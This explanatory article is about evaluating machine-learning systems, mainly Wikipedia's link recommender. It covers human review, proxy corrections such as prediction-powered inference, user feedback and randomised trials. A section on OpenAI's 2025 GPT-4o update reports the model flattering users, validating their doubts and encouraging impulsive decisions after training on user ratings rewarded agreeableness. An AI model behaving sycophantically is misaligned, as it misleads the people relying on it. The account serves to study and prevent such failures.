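| 0.78 and 0.80 | 6,500 |

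Evaluating translation systems takes samples of a similar size. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of their systems would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

Developers can reduce manual review by testing both models on the same items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that, across six sets of human translation ratings, rating different items for each system increased the variance of the comparison by between 16% and 181% on average. If both models suggest the same link, reviewers also need to judge it only once.

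A small review is much more useful for finding faults than for comparing good models. If a fault affects 2% of suggestions, a random sample of 120 has a 91% chance of containing at least one. A small sample can also show that a model is bad. The 2020 Vietnamese figure had a margin of error of about 0.085, but even the top of the range, 0.60, was too low for release.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

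A larger sample does not help if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Freitag and colleagues compared ratings from professional translators with the official results of the 2020 WMT translation competition. For Chinese to English, where crowdworkers had supplied the official ratings, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The professionals ranked one human translation second out of ten versions. Nine of the ten had official scores, and that translation's score was the lowest.

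This is partly because the official raters compared each translation with a human-written one instead of the Chinese original. But when Freitag and colleagues gave crowdworkers and professionals the same seven-point scale, the crowdworkers still ranked that translation seventh, while the professionals ranked it second. Many automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than the official human ratings did, so a poor human review can be less accurate than a good proxy.

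Professional translators also differ in how strictly they rate. The average number of penalty points each one gave differed from the group's average by up to about 20% for English to German and about 30% for Chinese to English. If a strict translator had rated one system and a lenient translator had rated another, the difference in strictness could have outweighed a real difference in quality.

Reviewers can also be too trusting. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked language models' answers for ten kinds of error. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but only 0.64 on whether an answer contained factual errors. The researchers then told models to answer in a confident or cautious tone, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Compared with these checks,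 crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in confident answers.

Most of these crowdworkers were paying attention. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be true. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its factuality. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained, knowledgeable raters would reduce this problem.

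Newer studies report similar or worse results with crowdworkers:

- *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement of only 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. The crowdworkers' ratings were also too generous.
- *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a study that spent almost £800 on ratings of summaries. Only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple attention check, although the researchers had screened them, run several trials and offered a bonus for passing.

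Quality checks don't catch every error either. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) had people record how research papers had produced their datasets, and had others check their answers. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the checked answers with help from a language model, they found that 26% were still wrong.

The best reviewers for links are experienced editors of the edition in question. They are scarce, so it is useful to get as much information as possible from each verdict.

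### Combining a small review with a large proxy set

Developers often have proxy scores for thousands of items and human verdicts on a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them:

corrected score = proxy mean on the large set + mean of (human − proxy) on the reviewed items

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 on 10,000 items according to the proxy, and people review another 200 random items from the same source. The proxy and the reviewer each score these outputs 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. They disagree on 30 of the 200 items (15%). The reviewer approves 16 outputs (8%) that the proxy marks wrong and rejects 14 (7%) that the proxy marks correct. The reviewer's scores are higher by an average of (16 − 14)/200 = 0.01, so the corrected accuracy is 0.81.

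On average this gives the right answer however biased the proxy is, because the reviewed items reveal the bias. But developers could also get an unbiased answer by ignoring the proxy and averaging the 200 human verdicts. The correction is worth the trouble only if its result varies less from sample to sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its variance, which we can write as

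variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here p is the proxy accuracy, N the size of the large set, d the share of reviewed items on which proxy and human disagree, b the difference between their means, and n the number of reviewed items. In the example, the variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.1499/200 ≈ 0.00077. The variance of the plain human average is 0.81 × 0.19/200 ≈ 0.00077, so the correction barely reduces the variance.

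This plain correction gives a more precise score than the human average alone only if d, the rate at which proxy and human disagree, is less than about a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. Here that limit is 0.154.

A weighted version avoids this problem:

corrected score = human mean on the reviewed items + λ × (proxy mean on the large set − proxy mean on the reviewed items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. Suppose the 200 reviewed items happen to be easy, with a proxy accuracy of 0.84 compared with 0.80 on the full set. The human average is probably too high as well, and with λ = 0.5 the formula lowers it by 0.02.

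The best weight is

λ = covariance of human and proxy scores / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the proxy scores)

In the example, 73% of the items are approved by both the proxy and the human. The covariance is therefore 0.73 − 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.082, and the best λ is about 0.50.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when the large set is much bigger than the reviewed sample, the share of human labels saved is about equal to the squared correlation between human and proxy scores. Here that is 0.082²/(0.16 × 0.1539) ≈ 0.27, so about 146 reviewed items combined with the proxy scores would give the same precision as 200 reviewed items alone.

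The benefit grows quickly as the proxy labels improve. The table also shows the case where proxy and human labels differ on only 5% of items, 3% in one direction and 2% in the other, with everything else unchanged.

| Disagreement | Method | 95% margin | Human labels needed for the same margin without the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Human average only | ±0.054 | 200 |
| 15% | Plain correction | ±0.054 | 201 |
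| 15% | Weighted correction | ±0.047 | 273 |
| 5% | Plain correction | ±0.032 | 580 |
| 5% | Weighted correction | ±0.030 | 653 |

At 5% disagreement, the weighted correction makes an estimate from 200 verdicts as precise as one from more than 600 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes a sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. The example with 15% disagreement has a squared correlation below 0.4.

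Gao and colleagues tested the method on their translation data by drawing small samples and comparing the results with the full set of human ratings. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a language model used as a judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Intervals from the weighted correction contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

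The method needs care with small samples because developers have to estimate λ from the same few verdicts. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test could then produce too many false positives. A permutation test was more reliable. It repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to show what results would arise by chance alone.

### Each model needs its own correction

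It is tempting to review one model's output and apply the same correction to the next model, but this works only if the proxy treats both alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can go wrong with a related method. This method estimates how often a judge approves correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects wrong ones (its specificity), and then works backwards:

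corrected accuracy = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge is wrong equally often on correct and incorrect answers, this is the same as subtracting the error rate e and dividing by 1 − 2e. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, the division magnifies any mistake in the other figures.

Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the correction's denominator was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. In simulations, prediction-powered inference with human labels for each model worked best.

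The gaps between proxy and human scores in 2021 varied so much between languages that Wikimedia would need a separate sample for each edition. That would take 60,000 verdicts for 300 editions, at 200 each.

### Why a proxy rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can save. They assume yes/no scores, random samples and a method that is unbiased and uses nothing but the scores. Under these conditions, they proved that no method beats the weighted correction, and that it makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the truth. They then proved that this factor is at most two if

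0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ accuracy

Agreement is the share of items on which the proxy gives the true verdict, and accuracy is the evaluated model's true accuracy. The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", mentions only LLM judges, but the proof covers any proxy, including crowdworkers and existing labels.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and the proxy marks all five wrong answers as wrong but also marks five right answers as wrong. The proxy's labels are then correct on 95 items, which makes the proxy exactly as accurate as the model. Only half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually wrong, and people have to check them to find out which. Here ρ² is 0.47, and each human label combined with the proxy is worth about 1.9 human labels used alone.

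This rule does not apply to the earlier example with 5% disagreement, because the proxy agreed with people on 95% of items while the model was right on only 81%. The same proxy becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time and the disagreement stayed at 3% and 2%, each human label would be worth only about 1.4 labels used without the proxy.

Real savings are often smaller than the limit. In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings slightly. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues found that an equivalent correction improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic measures of the time.

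Dorner and colleagues note that the savings can be larger if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) goes beyond the theorem's assumptions by using information about the items as well as their scores. Its method tries to identify the comparisons where a language model is likely to agree with people, and relies on the model's preferences mainly for those. On a set of 5,360 comparisons where the model's preferences tracked human ones only weakly, this method clearly beat the weighted correction, which had improved only marginally on human labels alone. The theorem still holds for methods that use only the scores.

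### Choosing which items people review

So far the reviewed items have been a random sample. In active testing, software chooses the items whose verdicts would change the result most. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Active Testing*, applied this to relation extraction on NYT10, the newspaper dataset with labels from Freebase. Their method repeats four steps:

1. For each unreviewed prediction, estimate the probability that it is really correct, using its automatic label and the model's confidence.
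2. Choose the items with probabilities nearest one half, since these are the most uncertain.
3. Have people label a batch of 20 pairs of names, and use the answers to improve the estimates.
4. Calculate the score from the human labels where they exist and the estimated probabilities elsewhere.

People labelled 100 pairs in this way, and the researchers measured the distance between the resulting precision–recall curve and one based on human labels for 500 random pairs. The distance fell from 0.55 with the automatic labels to 0.15 for BGRU+ATT, and from 0.72 to 0.17 for PCNN+ATT. Choosing the pairs also worked better than picking them at random, which left a distance of 0.28.

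Active testing corrected only part of the error, however. Among PCNN+ATT's 300 most confident predictions, 69% were correct according to the automatic labels, 83% according to active testing and 91% according to people. The method also took more work than producing the 100 new labels, because Li and colleagues started with 150 pairs that people had already checked.

The paper calls the method unbiased, but that assumes errors in the automatic labels are unrelated to the model's confidence once the true answer is known. This assumption is doubtful when the model has learned from labels with the same errors, as BERT seems to have done on this dataset. Prediction-powered inference with a random sample doesn't need the assumption, but it can't use hand-picked items without further adjustment, because a sample of doubtful cases would make the model look worse than it is. *Smarter Sampling for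 LLM Judges* addresses the same choice for language models used as judges, as well as the question of how many human labels are enough to check one.

### Correcting the labels does not correct the selection

All these methods correct errors in labels. If reviewers judge suggestions in the link recommender's test sentences, the corrected score will better estimate precision in opening sentences, but it still won't measure how the model performs in body text. To correct for the selection rule, reviewers have to judge suggestions from real use.

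The large proxy set, like the small reviewed sample, must come from real use. Suppose the proxy precision is 0.80 on opening sentences but would be 0.70 on the text that users see, where reviewers approve 0.75 of the suggestions. Adding the difference from real use to the opening-sentence score gives 0.80 + (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.85, ten points above the correct value of 0.75, which the reviewers' average alone would have given.

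This is a problem for Wikipedia because the existing labels would mark every live suggestion as wrong. A proxy that gives every item the same score has no correlation with human verdicts, so its best weight is zero.

Wikimedia could use a different proxy for this purpose, such as the recommender's own probability for each suggestion or a language model's rating of it. Software could score thousands of live suggestions with either one, and experienced editors could review a random sample of 200. Even if the new proxy were useless, the editors' reviews would still give the precision of the live suggestions to within about five or six percentage points.

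## Is feedback from users a better judge?

Newcomers who use Wikipedia's link recommender judge live suggestions every day, in many more languages than Wikimedia could find reviewers for. Their judgements also cover body text, which the proxy test set largely leaves out. But newcomers know less than other editors about the linking rules, and they judge only the suggestions the software shows them.

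### What each signal measures

An acceptance means that one person thought a link was good enough to add, or wanted to finish the task. Developers learn more from a rejection, because users can give a reason. MediaWiki's *Growth/Personalized first day/Structured tasks/Add a link*, the project page for the feature, reports about 8,600 reasons that newcomers gave in January and February 2022. Of these, 53% were that almost everyone knows what the linked thing is, 25% were that the link led to the wrong article, and 8% were that the link text should be longer or shorter. So newcomers notice unnecessary links at least some of the time.

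A skip is harder to interpret. The user may not know the subject, or may just want to move on.

A revert comes from a different person, often one with more experience, and it usually undoes the whole edit. If the edit added three links, the revert doesn't show which one was bad. Wikimedia's analysts normally count only reverts within 48 hours, so they miss mistakes that take longer to find.

Developers can also run a randomised trial, giving the feature to only some users, and compare what the two groups do. This measures how the whole feature affects behaviour, not what users think of any particular link.

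### The triggers in the 2021 launch plan

Before the launch in Arabic, Bengali, Czech and Vietnamese in May 2021, staff decided which early results would make them investigate. According to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, they would check the model and adjust its threshold if the rejection rate was above 30%. They would look for problems in the editing process if fewer than 75% of the people who started a task completed it. They would also analyse reverts if link edits were reverted significantly more often than edits from an older task, in which newcomers had to find places for links themselves.

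A low rejection rate can be misleading, because people who accept every link never reject the bad ones. Staff therefore added a check for over-acceptance and considered excluding those people from the rejection rate. MediaWiki gives the results for the first two and a half weeks.

| | Users who registered after the launch | Users who registered before it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions answered | 825 | 2,248 |
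| Accepted | 72.4% | 65.1% |
| Rejected | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Skipped | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| Edits reverted within 48 hours | 28 of 290 (9.7%) | 49 of 958 (5.1%) |
| Users who accepted every suggestion | 31 of 96 | 10 of 64 |

The overall rejection rate was 23.4%, below the trigger. If staff had counted skips as rejections, it would have been 32.9%, above the trigger. The revert rate was also acceptable, since editors reverted 34.9% of new users' edits in the older task. Only the completion rate, at 57%, was low enough to require an investigation.

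The low rejection rate among new users suggests that they let more bad links through than longer-standing users did. Staff expected about 75% of the suggestions to be good, so careful users should have rejected about 25%. New users rejected only 15%, while longer-standing users rejected 27% and had about half as many of their edits reverted. This comparison is limited because the two groups differ in other ways, and a few very active people may have given many of the 2,248 answers.

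It is hard to tell how many of the 31 new users who accepted everything were careless. If each suggestion has a 75% chance of being good, a careful user who sees three will be right to accept them all 42% of the time. Of the 25 users across both groups who had completed at least five sessions, only one had accepted everything. MediaWiki takes this as a sign that people start to reject links as they continue. But the careless users may have left early, and anyone who sees more suggestions is also more likely to see a bad one.

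A related problem had already appeared in September 2020, when ten people tried prototypes of the feature. As they worked through several suggestions, they paid more attention to the link text and its target and less to the article. That makes it easy to accept a link to a page that has a matching name but is about something else.

### When a mistake counts as a success

The repeated link from Cecil Duncan's article to the wrong hockey association is this kind of mistake. Wikimedia Phabricator's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted* explains why the software kept suggesting it. If a newcomer declines a suggestion, the software stops showing it. If a newcomer accepts it and publishes the edit, the software records a success. A later revert doesn't change that record, so the editor's three reverts had no effect on the suggestion.

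The 2026 ticket proposes two remedies. The software could stop offering any suggestion an editor has reverted, or engineers could use reverted links as negative examples when training the model. The first would have stopped the hockey link after one revert. The second could also reduce similar mistakes in other articles, but it needs enough reverts for the model to learn from.

There may be few reverts to count. In early 2026 an engineer analysed how people had responded to the recommendations, and reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the revert rate on English Wikipedia was around 1%. The engineer warned that any conclusion from revert data had to account for this. Wikimedia would need about 7,700 edits with each of two models to reliably detect a rise in the revert rate from 1% to 1.5%.

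The 1% revert rate may understate the share of accepted links that are bad, because a bad link stays if nobody notices it or bothers to remove it. The English volunteer disapproved of 22% of suggestions in 2021, and English users rejected 13% in summer 2025. If 22% of suggestions were still bad by the volunteer's standard, and users rejected only bad ones, about 9 of the 87 links accepted from every 100 suggestions would be bad, roughly ten times the revert rate. However, the volunteer and the users may have judged different kinds of suggestion.

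In the log that OKarakaya-WMF opened, an engineer suggested counting reverted links as rejections. This would lower the English acceptance rate by only about one percentage point, because so few links are reverted.

### What users never see

Users see only an article's top few suggestions, so developers can't learn from acceptance rates whether the other suggestions were good, or which good links the model never considered. This means they can't use acceptance rates to calculate recall. They can also raise the acceptance rate without improving the model, by raising the threshold.

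This selection makes the model's probabilities look less useful than they are. In the 2026 analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, the correlation between the model's probability and whether users accepted a suggestion was only 0.11. The position of the link in the article made almost no difference. Acceptance correlated most strongly, at 0.2, with how similar the two articles were. The engineer did not consider any of these correlations meaningful.

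But even a perfect set of probabilities would give a low correlation here. Suppose that 70% of suggestions with a probability of 0.70 really are good, and likewise for every other value, and that users always judge correctly. Then

correlation = standard deviation of the probabilities / √(a(1 − a))

where a is the acceptance rate. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.58. If users see only suggestions between 0.6 and 1, it drops to 0.29, and between 0.8 and 1 it is 0.19. The observed 0.11 is still lower, but it is much weaker evidence against the model than it first appears.

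Developers could learn more by showing a few randomly chosen suggestions from below the threshold. Many of these would be bad, so it would be better to show them to experienced reviewers than to newcomers.

### Accepted links can become test labels

User feedback may also affect the proxy test set. Accepted suggestions become ordinary links, and the test set counts every link as an editor's label, so a new model can score higher by repeating an older model's suggestions. This is an inference from how the feature and the test set work, not a measured effect.

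Suppose a new model finds 45% of the links that editors made on their own, but 90% of those that came from the older model. If the older model's links make up 5% of the labels, measured recall is

0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.47

which is two points too high. Precision would rise too, because more suggestions would match a label. Some of the accepted links are good, so the model deserves credit for them. The trouble is that another model with equally good but different suggestions would get no such help.

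The selection rule could increase the effect. Once a newcomer accepts a suggestion in an article that had no links, the article can supply a test sentence that the model chose. The same links also enter the training data and the anchor dictionary, where they make the linked phrase look more popular with editors.

English Wikipedia has so many older links that the effect there is probably small. It could be larger in a small edition where newcomers use the feature heavily and few people check their edits. Engineers could measure the effect by leaving accepted links out of the labels and seeing how much the score changes.

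### The English Wikipedia trial

Wikimedia built the feature mainly to help people start editing, and none of these signals shows whether it does. English Wikipedia's editors also wanted evidence that the benefit would justify the extra work for patrollers. They asked for a gradual release, which gave Wikimedia a chance to run a randomised trial (an A/B test).

The Add Link experiment began with 2% of newcomers, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator ticket *Add Link (structured): Introduce the no-link-recommendation variant*. Staff then planned to increase this to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, according to another Phabricator ticket. Newcomers in the control group did not get the link task. The analysis plan, also on Phabricator, used constructive activation as the main measure, with retention and reverts as secondary ones, and separated mobile web users from desktop users.

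A new user reaches constructive activation by making an article edit that nobody reverts within 48 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document past interventions' impact on constructive activation* specifies that the edit must come within 24 hours of registration. Constructive retention means returning on a different day and making another edit that nobody reverts.

A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator summarises the results for mobile web:

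- Constructive activation rose by 33.7%.
- Constructive retention rose by 3.7%.
- The revert rate fell by 19.6%.

These appear to be relative changes. In 2024, about 17.6% of people who registered on mobile web reached constructive activation. If the English control group had a similar rate, the feature led about six more people per 100 to reach it. The effect on retention was much smaller, and the summary gives no margin of error for it. It also gives no desktop results, so these figures don't show that the feature helps all newcomers.

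The lower revert rate is good for patrollers, but it doesn't show that the links are right. Suppose newcomers without the feature make 100 edits and other editors revert 25. A similar group with the feature makes the same edits plus 30 link edits, and other editors revert the same 25 plus one link edit. The revert rate falls from 25% to 20% (26/130), as much as in the trial, although the other edits are no better. There is one more revert in total, and patrollers have 30 more edits to check.

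The trial also compared newcomers who had the feature with newcomers who didn't, so it can't show which of two models is better. Just as many newcomers might become editors with a model that suggests slightly worse links, if the task were equally easy. To compare models, Wikimedia would have to assign newcomers randomly to one or the other.

An earlier trial came closer to separating the effect of the suggestions from that of the invitation to edit. In 2021, on ten Wikipedias, one group got suggested links, another got the older task without suggestions, and a control group got neither. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, activation was 16.9% higher with suggested links than in the control group, and 5.4% higher with the older task. The suggestions and the simpler editing process together therefore raised activation more than the older task did, but the trial can't show how much each contributed.

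*"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* (Bayer, 2024) describes mostly null results from a larger trial of the page on which newcomers find such tasks. The trial covered 244,060 accounts on 27 Wikipedias. People who had registered to read became more likely to make a constructive edit, but those who were already editing when they registered became less likely to do so. Acceptance rates could not have shown either effect, because they cover only people who use a feature.

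Wikimedia gave the link task to all English newcomers on 3 September 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Product Analytics* compares the months before and after. Among registered users with no more than 100 edits, the share of edits that survived 48 hours rose from 82.9% to 83.7%. The change was statistically significant, but the analyst noted that other events could have caused it. A before-and-after comparison is useful for detecting unexpected harm, but it is much weaker evidence of a benefit than the trial.

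For later releases, staff relied on lighter monitoring. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Growth Team* lists checks on engagement, completion, reverts and technical errors, but no trigger for rejections or over-acceptance. The Japanese, Chinese and Urdu editions passed all of these checks in December 2025. A Chinese user complained about links to countries that month, so a normal revert rate did not mean that editors were happy with the links.

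### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more user feedback than Wikimedia, but that feedback still led it to release a bad model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

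OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new version of its model before release. Results on the offline tests, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness, were generally good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and none of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

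OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report how much each change contributed. But if people tend to reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in an A/B test that uses the same ratings. The training and the test then share an error, as they do when one program labels both the training data and the test data.

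Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that an update caused higher ratings but not that higher ratings are a good thing. Wikimedia's trial had some protection because an edit counted as constructive only if no other editor reverted it. Private conversations with a chatbot lack this check because no third person is there to object.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good.
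- It would give expert testers' impressions more weight.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

The experts' doubts were a reason to investigate further before release, although they did not prove that the update was bad, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Investigating further would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing the update.

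### Reactions to chatbots as labels

Users also give a chatbot feedback in their next message, for example by correcting an answer or repeating a question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative.

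Software had trouble recognising user feedback. When GPT-4o mini labelled every message in these conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also a poor sign of quality. Users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M many of them were trying to coax the model into doing something harmful.

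Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to questions where users had complained, giving it either the question and the complaint or the question alone, and trained smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a set of short questions when trained on answers written with the complaints, and 6.38 when trained on answers written without them. On a harder set, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before this training.

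A language model marked both tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges undervalue feedback. The researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

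They also used real complaints, and looked at cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem. A language model judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. These cases are less certain than the planted errors. The researchers determined automatically whether an answer had fixed the problem, and the automatic verdicts agreed only weakly with their own on real complaints (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 on planted errors.

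The two studies are easier to reconcile if complaints are useful as instructions but unreliable as labels. A complaint can tell a model exactly what one person wants without showing that the first answer was wrong for anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. They had a language model decide which complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%. A developer who counted every complaint as an error would therefore mark many reasonable answers as wrong.

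### Which evidence to use for which question

User acceptance is a better guide than a proxy score to whether users will take a model's live suggestions, but experienced editors are better judges of whether those suggestions are right. The table ranks the evidence on each question for a link recommender.

| Question | Best evidence | Second best | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has retraining broken the model? | Proxy score | Manual review | Reverts, which come late and are rare |
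| Does the model miss good links? | Manual review of whole articles | Proxy recall | Acceptance and reverts |
| Are the displayed links right, and do they follow the style guide? | Manual review by experienced editors | Acceptance, with reverted links counted as rejections | A trial of the whole feature |
| Do users accept more of a new model's suggestions? | Acceptance, with users randomly assigned to a model | Acceptance before and after the change | Proxy score |
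| Which bad links do newcomers let through? | Manual review of accepted links | Reverts | Acceptance |
| Does the feature help people become editors? | A randomised trial | Behaviour before and after the release | Proxy score |

If Wikimedia could add only one check, it could have experienced editors review a random sample of accepted links that nobody has reverted. Those links all count as successes now, and some will become labels in the next test set.
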